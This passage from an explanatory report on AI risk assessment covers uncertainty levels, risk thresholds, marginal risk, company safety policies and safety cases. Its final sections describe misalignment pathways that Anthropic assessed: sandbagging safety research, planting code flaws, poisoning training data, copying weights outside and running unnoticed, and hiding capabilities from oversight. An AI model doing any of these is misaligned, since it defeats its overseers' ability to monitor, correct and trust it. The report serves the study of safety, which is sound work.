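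## Stating uncertainty when probabilities are poorly known

An assessor who reports only the median of a survey hides how much the experts disagreed, but a government can't do much with a long list of guesses. Assessors need ways to report an estimate and show how weak it is.

### Six levels of analysis

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguished six levels at which analysts can treat uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher ones in high-stakes decisions about AI. The table applies each level to the ransomware model, using invented figures for a country with 10,000 dental practices.

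| Level | What the assessor reports | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Hazard | The model can break into a practice's network. | One successful test |
| 1. Worst case | All 10,000 practices lose $250,000 each, or $2.5 billion in total. | The number of practices and the most that one could lose |
| 2. Plausible upper bound | The 2,000 practices with old software and no offline copy lose $250,000 each, or $500 million in total. | A survey of practices' software and backups |
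| 3. Best estimate | Expected losses are $19.4 million a year. | An estimate of every factor in the risk model |
| 4. Risk curve | The chance of losing more than $12 million in a year is 50%. It is 10% for $42 million and 1% for $120 million. | A probability distribution for every factor, and Monte Carlo sampling to combine them |
| 5. Family of risk curves | The chance of losing more than $42 million is 10% on the middle curve, 2% on the lowest and 35% on the highest. | Separate estimates from several experts or risk models |

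Assessors do not always need the top level. If practices can get offline backups for free, a level 0 analysis is enough to justify recommending the backups. Paté-Cornell accepts a purely verbal judgement when the right response is obvious, and thinks one is often unavoidable in an emergency. Most published assessments of AI stop at level 0, even though the right response is seldom obvious.

A worst-case estimate requires no probabilities, which is an advantage when none are available. It is informative for dental practices because the number of practices limits the damage. For loss of control, the worst case is human extinction with any highly capable system, so a level 1 analysis does not help a developer choose between two such systems. Level 2 is more realistic, but assessors may disagree about what is plausible, and a cautious bound on one risk is hard to compare with a less cautious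 bound on another.

Level 5 separates chance from ignorance, which a single curve combines. Suppose ten experts all put the chance of a very bad year at 10%. On a second question, five say 1% and five say 19%. A single curve would show 10% in both cases. But in the second case some of the experts must be badly wrong, and a study to find out which ones are wrong could change the decision.

Even drawing a family of curves requires some knowledge of the risk. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) treats ignorance as a separate category, in which people do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and cannot give even a meaningful range. Parts of the loss-of-control problem may fall into this category. For those parts, an assessor should stop at a lower level and explain why.

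### Bands and bounds

For risks with little or no history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a likelihood band instead of an exact probability. The highest band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. A separate bottom level, for the practically impossible, starts at 1 in a trillion, which leaves a gap between it and the lowest band. Familiar examples illustrate each band. The chance that lightning will strike a particular person this year, for instance, is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million. Six severity levels run from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

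Bands discourage false precision, but they also hide large differences. A 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths and a nearly 1 in 10 chance of nearly 40,000 deaths are both rated risk level 6, although the expected number of deaths is 7 in the first case and almost 4,000 in the second. The headline result is the highest level reached by any scenario, so it is the same for fifty scenarios at level 6 as for one, though a separate table shows how many there are.

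To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest breaking a scenario into steps, as in this simple example with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor wants the chance that criminals will use the ransomware model to disable a region's hospitals within a year. She puts the first factor between 1 in 10 and 1, and each of the other two between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The product then lies between these values:

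Lowest: 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Highest: 1 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 100

An assessor who multiplies three numbers, each known to within a factor of ten, knows the product only to within a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. That range spans three likelihood bands, so if the attack would kill at least 700 people, the risk level could be 3, 4 or 5.

The product reaches these extremes only if all three factors are at the same end of their ranges. If the factors vary independently, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the product is between about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 470, which is only a 46-fold range. But the assessor chose bands because she did not know where in each range the true value was, so she may have no grounds for treating all values as equally likely. The factors may also not be independent, because a more capable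 AI model could raise all three at once.

Probability bounds analysis avoids both assumptions. The assessor carries the lowest and highest values through the calculation and draws two probability curves, instead of one, that should enclose the true curve. She can also allow for links between failures that nobody has measured. Suppose a filter misses 10% of criminals and account checks miss 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of criminals get past both. If the same criminals fool both, 10% get past, and if there is no overlap, none do. Without evidence about the overlap, the developer can say only that between 0 and 10% of criminals get past both.

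Wide bounds can still be enough for a decision. A developer that accepts a risk of up to 1 in 50 could accept a risk anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would first have to narrow the range for at least one of the factors. Both decisions depend on the judgement used to set the bounds. If that judgement is wrong and the chance of misuse is really 1 in 2, for example, the true risk could be well above the upper bound.

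### Which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis helps assessors decide which factor to study further. They change one input at a time across its plausible range and recalculate the result. The ransomware model's best estimate of $19.4 million came from 120 gangs making 15 attempts each, with an 18% success rate and $60,000 of damage per success.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected harm per year |
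|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 to 150 | $16.2 million to $24.3 million |
| Attempts per gang | 5 to 45 | $6.5 million to $58.3 million |
| Probability of success | 0.10 to 0.30 | $10.8 million to $32.4 million |
| Damage per success | $30,000 to $120,000 | $9.7 million to $38.9 million |

The number of attempts matters most here, so better data on how often gangs attack would be more useful than a better count of gangs. The assessor can also work out how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision. If the developer's limit is $25 million, the total exceeds it once each gang makes more than 19 attempts a year, rather than the 15 used in the estimate. Nobody knows the number of attempts that accurately, so the estimate can't show whether the risk is above or below the limit.

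Changing inputs one at a time can understate the range of possible results. If all four inputs are at the top of their ranges, the expected harm is $243 million, far above any figure in the table.

### Several models side by side

Sensitivity analysis changes the numbers in a risk model but not its structure, which may also be wrong. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers use their first 100 failures to design the next attempt. A risk model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

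Assessors can test the effect of such an assumption by building a second model without it. Suppose model A treats each ransomware attack as independent, while in model B the gangs learn from their failures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $200 million |
| Harm prevented by offline backups | $10 million | $80 million |
| Harm prevented by better login security | $6 million | $50 million |
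| Harm prevented by stricter refusals | $2 million | $30 million |

The totals differ tenfold, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. The shared ranking shows which safeguard to try first, but not always whether to pay for it. If backups for every practice cost $15 million a year, they are worth the money in model B but not in model A. The agreement is also less reassuring if both models use estimates from the same experts.

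Averaging the two totals gives $110 million, which neither model supports. Models of AI catastrophe also have no track record by which to weight them. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) makes the broader point that data cannot quantify uncertainty about which scientific theory is correct. It is therefore better to report both totals and the assumption that separates them.

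### The dispute over numbers

Kaplan and Garrick thought that scarce data made probability all the more necessary. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare catastrophes. Two assessors may both report a 1% risk, one after studying thousands of cases and the other on a hunch, and readers cannot tell the difference from the number alone.

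Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that verbal ratings are even less informative. When Anthropic changed a risk rating from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether its estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold. Numerical predictions are also easier to test. If an assessor predicts that 18% of attacks will succeed and 40% do, the error is obvious, but a prediction of "moderate" success could fit both 18% and 40%.

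Paté-Cornell also objects that verbal assessments often mix facts with the assessors' feelings and generally ignore connections between events. Her examples include three storms that met off the coast of Maine and did much more damage than they would have done one after another. An assessor who has rated three risks "low" has no rule for working out the risk of all three together.

Critics answer that people trust numbers too much. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, give the same warning, especially about numerical indicators that look precise. An estimate of AI risk can also seem more authoritative because it uses formulas similar to those in insurance and reactor safety, but analysts in those fields have records of real failures to put into them.

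A 2006 proposal by the US Office of Management and Budget, reviewed by the National Academies, would have required a range of plausible estimates for any quantified risk. However, the National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) reports that EPA often put its uncertainty analyses in appendices and did not necessarily include the ranges in its summaries. An official who read only the summary could easily mistake the estimate for a measurement.

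The objection that numbers leave out what people cannot count is harder to answer. The National Academies have noted that critical aspects of risk often need qualitative evaluation. A total that includes a ransom can leave out the loss of patients' trust in their dentist, which has no price. Wisakanto and colleagues include some harms of this kind in their severity scale, which puts serious riots in several cities on the same level as 20 deaths or $200 million in damage. That keeps riots in the assessment, but the comparison is a value judgement, and people who disagree with it have little reason to accept the resulting risk level. Assessors could instead describe such harms in words next to the numbers and let the decision-maker weigh them.

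Numerical probabilities are therefore easier to justify for cybercrime than for loss of control, where a precise figure may reflect little more than one person's confidence.

### Checking a model of something that has never happened

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that models of AI catastrophe cannot be checked this way, because their purpose is to help prevent the events that would test them. A few years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about the risk, because five such years are almost as likely if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 (95%) as if it is 1 in 10,000 (99.95%).

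Uplift trials can test parts of a risk model, though nobody can run a trial of the final step of a pandemic scenario. Paté-Cornell explains that such tests are more useful the closer they are to real conditions, as when engineers put a model building on a table that simulates an earthquake. Assessors can also use data from similar systems, as the designers of the first nuclear power plants did with reactors in US Navy submarines. For loss of control, they might start with records of how dishonest employees evade company controls, though an AI system may behave very differently. Even if every part of a risk model is accurate, the whole can be wrong because steps depend on each other or a route to harm is missing.

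Near misses provide evidence about how far events can go before something stops them. Paté-Cornell describes how the crew of a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico ignored several near misses before the 2010 disaster. The well had not yet failed catastrophically, and they hoped it would not do so while they were responsible for it. For AI, a near miss might be an agent that gets past one control before another stops it. Suppose this happens at a company 60 times in a year, and the second control works every time. The company has learned a lot about the first control, but by the rule of three, the second could still fail as much as 5% of the time. A more capable agent might also get past it more often.

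In backtesting, assessors give a risk model only the information available at some past date, then compare its predictions with what happened next. For example, they could enter data up to the end of 2024 and predict ransomware losses in 2025. Experts at the workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues warned that sources can differ widely on the damage from attacks, so a mismatch might be due to inaccurate records. Modellers who already know the outcome may also adjust their assumptions until the model fits. A good match would support the model's estimates for common attacks, but not for a catastrophe unlike anything in the data.

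Assessors can also check whether a model's results are stable. Jackson and colleagues suggest using Shapley values, which measure an input's importance by its average effect on the result over every order in which the inputs could be added. If, for example, the number of attempts is the most important input no matter which expert supplies the estimates, the model is at least consistent. It could still be wrong, since a model that omits an important factor can pass the same test.

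A risk model that passes all these checks can still go out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the assessors are in it, then updating the model when important evidence changes instead of relying only on a fixed schedule. For the ransomware model, one entry might state that each gang makes 15 attempts a year, supported by a single police report. If a new report put the figure at 40, the assessor would know which number to change, and the expected harm would rise from $19.4 million to $52 million.

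## Thresholds and marginal risk

To decide whether to release the ransomware model, its developer needs a limit on acceptable harm as well as an estimate of the expected harm. Even if the estimate of $19.4 million a year were perfect, somebody would still have to set that limit. Aviation and nuclear regulators set theirs decades ago, starting from risks that people already lived with.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

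Aircraft designers have to show that any failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived the number from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it:

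1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. If all 100 kinds were exactly at the limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have one such accident a year. Milder failures have looser limits, such as 1 in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill a few passengers. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

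In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals, including that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. Engineers usually work with a simpler target of no more than one severe core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A country with 100 reactors at that level should expect one such accident a century.

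AI developers have no comparable accident record, so they have mostly set thresholds for what their models can do, which is easier to test.

### The same model above and below the limit

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a decision. A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that people will accept, based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

Suppose the developer of the ransomware model sets one of each. The capability threshold is the ability to break into a typical dental practice's network, which the model has. The risk threshold is $10 million of added harm a year. In the earlier calculation, expected harm was $5 million without AI and $19.4 million if every gang could use the model, so the model adds at most $14.4 million. If the added harm is proportional to the share of gangs that get useful help, it depends on the release as follows:

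| Release | Gangs that get useful help | Added harm per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted security firms only | 5% | $0.7 million | Yes |
| Public service with refusals and account checks | 50% | $7.2 million | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | 100% | $14.4 million | No |

If someone then publishes a reliable way around the refusals and the share of gangs helped by the public service rises to 80%, the added harm becomes $11.5 million. The model is now over the risk threshold, although its abilities have not changed.

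Capability thresholds are useful as early warnings because a developer can test for an ability before it has a good estimate of the risk. A model can also cross a threshold while its estimated risk is still low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

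### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger and a "Critical" one could create a new kind of danger. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development as well.

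On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, while other work continued. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

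OpenAI also restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no probability, so outsiders can check whether Astra crossed the capability threshold more easily than whether the remaining risk was low enough. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

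Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- Known chemical or biological weapons: AI significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use them.
- New chemical or biological weapons: AI can stand in for the few specialists whose skills a well-funded team would otherwise need.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on a system that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.
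- Automated research: AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which means making two years' progress in one. If the effective computing power behind AI normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) to meet the threshold, not 18-fold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold might therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not that part of OpenAI's.

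Anthropic has found its research threshold hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 9 November the company said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much a capability threshold can depend on a forecast.

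Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", and its policy calls for explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). It also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI left out of its own framework because it considers persuasion a problem for society as a whole to solve.

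### How bad is catastrophic?

California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and involves an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

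OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under California's definition but fall well short of both companies' definitions. None of the three definitions specifies how likely such an event must be for the risk to be unacceptable.

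The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, has proposed shared risk tiers to make such judgements more consistent. The idea resembles aviation's sliding scale, which requires worse failures to be rarer. For example, a government might tolerate a 1 in 100 annual chance of an incident that kills 50 people, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills a million. Developers would then have a common scale, but a model whose estimated risk covers a wide range could still fall into several tiers.

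### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic tied capability thresholds to fixed sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers took the commitment to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

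The new policy instead recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and lets them decide how to make it. For known biological weapons, for instance, a developer would have to argue that neither ordinary access to its model nor stolen weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous. But Anthropic promises to delay its own work until it has such an argument only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. If its competitors all have strong safety measures, it promises to match them.

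Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high. The strictest security standard it had considered, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, was "currently not possible", according to the research organisation RAND. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

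In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund argued that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would also have been a costly, and therefore credible, warning to governments. The new policy weakened plans for future security and removed an earlier research threshold that would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

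Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. An escape clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be so expensive.

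Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. The decision weakens the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back without a rule. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and a fixed threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold it to.

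### If others will release it anyway

Marginal risk is the risk that one system adds to what already exists from other systems and tools. Absolute risk includes the whole danger, whoever else contributes to it. A developer that relies on marginal risk to justify a release might argue as follows:

1. Other developers offer systems with similar abilities, or soon will.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse this system could use one of those instead.
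3. Withholding this system would therefore prevent little harm.
4. A developer is responsible only for the harm that its own release adds.
5. The release is therefore acceptable.

Similar test scores alone do not establish that other systems are substitutes. If a rival offers the same hacking ability only to vetted security firms, a ransomware gang cannot switch to it. The gang also cannot use a system that is expected soon but does not exist yet, and a six-month delay might give dental practices time to install backups.

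A bigger problem with holding a developer responsible only for what it adds is that the combined harm can go unaccounted for. Suppose AI adds $100 million of ransomware damage a year, and ten developers each account for a tenth. Each can call its $10 million small beside the other $90 million, but if all ten release their models on that basis, the damage is still $100 million. If the ten models are perfect substitutes, withdrawing any one would not reduce the damage, so each developer can truthfully put its marginal risk at zero, even though the ten models together cause all of the damage.

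Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose each model's safeguards stop 90% of gangs, and a gang that fails with one model tries the next. If the safeguards fail independently, the share of gangs that eventually get help is:

With nine models: 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

With ten models: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Each developer compares the world with and without its own model and finds a difference of about 4 percentage points. Ten such differences add up to 39 points, so no developer's assessment includes the other 26 of the 65 points.

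Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a single developer can decide only whether there will be nine models or ten, not whether there will be any, and that marginal risk measures the effect of that decision. This is a good reply for a developer that has no influence over the others. It is much weaker for a leading company whose releases push its rivals to hurry, and it does not apply to a government, which can regulate all ten at once.

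### Open weights and moving baselines

Marginal risk has been especially important in the debate about models whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should compare what such models let people do with what they could already do using web searches and closed models. They found that existing research was not enough to make that comparison well. The same year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also focused on marginal risk and advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

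Comparing a model with what is already available prevents people from blaming it for repeating information found in any library. The comparison should cover safeguards as well as abilities, since users of an open model can remove its safeguards. The first open model with a dangerous ability deserves by far the closest assessment, because it may add a great deal of risk, while the second adds little once the first is widely available.

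Developers can stop the baseline from rising by fixing its date. OpenAI measures whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. California's definition of catastrophic risk instead excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, so a developer can't use the exclusion simply because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

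### Keeping the total in view

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release and lack of protection, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but may not prevent one, because if a rival's standards keep falling, a company can keep lowering its own and still be slightly more protective.

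Anthropic requires its risk reports to state the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even when its own contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to it, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Stating the absolute risk shows readers the total that a marginal comparison leaves out, but does not reduce it.

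Only a limit on all developers together would solve the problem of ten developers each adding a small share of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of AI development, though he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. A government could also set a limit on total risk and divide it, as aviation regulators did. If it would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and ten developers each had five serious pathways to assess, the limit for each pathway would be 1 in 50,000. If another ten developers entered the market, the limit would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Current risk models are precise enough only to show that a developer is far outside such a limit.

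## Structured arguments that a system is safe

Risk models cannot yet show that an AI system is just inside a risk limit, so a developer must justify releasing one in some other way. Regulators in several older industries ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into subclaims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each subclaim. The developer also writes down the assumptions that connect these claims.

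A safety case for offering the ransomware model as a public service might look like this:

- Top claim: the service will add no more than $10 million a year to ransomware damage.
  - Subclaim: no more than 69% of gangs will get useful help from it.
    - Evidence: in trials, professional intruders got past the refusals and account checks about half the time.
    - Assumption: criminals are not much better at this than the professionals.
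  - Subclaim: if every gang got useful help, the added damage would be $14.4 million.
    - Evidence: the risk model.
    - Assumption: the risk model leaves out no serious kind of attack.
  - Subclaim: nobody will steal the weights.
    - Evidence: an outside security audit.

In a safety case, a risk model is one piece of evidence among several. An assessor building a risk model starts with scenarios and combines them into an overall estimate of risk, while someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and works out what would have to be true for it to hold. A safety case can also include evidence that is hard to quantify, such as an audit.

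Britain did much to spread the practice. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators prepare a safety case for every offshore installation, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992. Operators then had to show that their platforms were safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find something wrong. That approach suits a new technology because regulators can ask for an argument before they know enough to write detailed rules.

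### Cannot, could not get away with it, would not

Developers have three main ways to argue that an AI system is safe:

- Inability: the system lacks the skill to cause the harm, even if someone asks it to or it tries.
- Safeguards: the system may have the skill, but filters, monitoring or access controls would stop it in time.
- Disposition: the system could cause the harm but would not try to.

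The argument that a system is unable to cause serious harm is the simplest, and the first to stop holding as models improve. Safeguards can work against both criminals and a misbehaving system, but the developer has to show that neither can get around them. The argument that a system is not disposed to cause harm matters most for loss of control, and it depends on tests of the system's tendencies, which the system may recognise as tests.

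Anthropic used all three in its first published safety case about misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the case as practice for obligations that might later apply under the company's safety policy. Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says these general points were not sufficient on their own. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the company therefore also examined nine specific pathways to sabotage, with a couple of pages of argument for each.

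The inability argument soon weakened. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, above which a full case on misalignment would have been required. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To rely less on that judgement, it had already promised to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

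### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence in the whole argument should be:

0.95¹⁰ = 60%

To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each claim. The 60% is the chance that the argument is sound, which is different from the chance that the system is safe. If one claim is false, the system may still cause no harm, but the developer can't use this argument to show it.

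The result changes if the claims share an assumption, such as that tests reveal what the system can do. Suppose the developer is 96% confident in that assumption. If it is true, each claim has a 99% chance of being true, and if it is false, all ten fail. Each claim taken alone is still about 95% likely, but the chance that all ten are true is now:

0.96 × 0.99¹⁰ = 87%

Confidence rises because the failures tend to happen together, which leaves more cases with no failure. If the developer knows nothing about how the claims are related, confidence could be anywhere from 50%, if no two claims ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together.

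Some claims support a conclusion separately, so that any one of them would be enough. With two independent arguments, each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

If two alternative arguments for a safety claim both depend on an assumption that is only 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one of them is sound cannot exceed 90%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption does not raise this limit. Reviewers therefore need to know which claims must all be true, which are alternatives, and which assumptions they share.

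### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report contains a much more formal argument about misalignment than the 2025 pilot. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, but the argument concentrates on two, Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The argument is about the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

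Anthropic lists eight pathways, which fall into pairs:

- Safety research: the model holds back effort across this work, or deliberately undermines particular projects.
- Future models: it hides flaws in code to help later misaligned models, or poisons the data used to train them.
- Escape: it copies its own weights to outside computers, or keeps running unnoticed inside the company.
- Other organisations: it undermines research at other large AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

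The total risk is the sum of three parts: misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through these eight pathways, misalignment that arises by itself and does harm in another way, and misalignment that a person or another AI system introduced deliberately. Anthropic argues that the last two are low and spends most of its effort on the first.

It divides that first part again. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it likely exists, and otherwise unknown. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

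Risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The commentary *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* sets out how the company rates each factor and which of its eight numbered claims supports the rating:

| Misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
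| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Different factors keep the risk down in each row. Known misalignment exists, so the argument depends on its being mild. Anthropic thinks models that misbehave are mostly trying too hard to finish a task. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the harm has no rating and safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent it, so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

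Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. It has not seen such misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. It thinks its actual training methods are unlikely to have produced a problem that stayed hidden until deployment, and its tests of the finished models found none. From two of these lines Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely", yet it combines them into "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the lines support the claim separately, as with the two arguments that were each 80% likely to be sound, but less so if one mistaken assumption could undermine all four.

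### The premise behind the others

The four lines all depend on the assumption in Claim 1, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight the company uses to assess and restrain them. Claim 1 determines how much Anthropic can infer from finding nothing, although it is not a factor in the calculation.

Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If the model is bad at hiding misalignment, an audit would catch it 90% of the time, so a clean audit lowers that probability to about 1%. If the model is good at hiding it and the audit would catch it only 10% of the time, a clean audit lowers the probability only to about 9%. An assessor who is 90% sure that the model is bad at hiding should estimate about 2% after a clean audit, so a 10% doubt about Claim 1 nearly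 doubles the estimated remaining risk.

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models do poorly in tests of whether they can reason without writing down the steps, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose the right moment to act. But a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that skill in these tests. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that it may have underestimated covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though not because of this evidence, and expects it to become less true as models improve.

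Claim 1 is also narrower than Anthropic's inability claim of 2025, which was that its model could not reliably do long, complex tasks at all. By August 2026, the leading claim was that its models could not do harm in secret, though Anthropic still claimed later in the argument that they were not capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plot without mistakes.

### Monitoring as a premise

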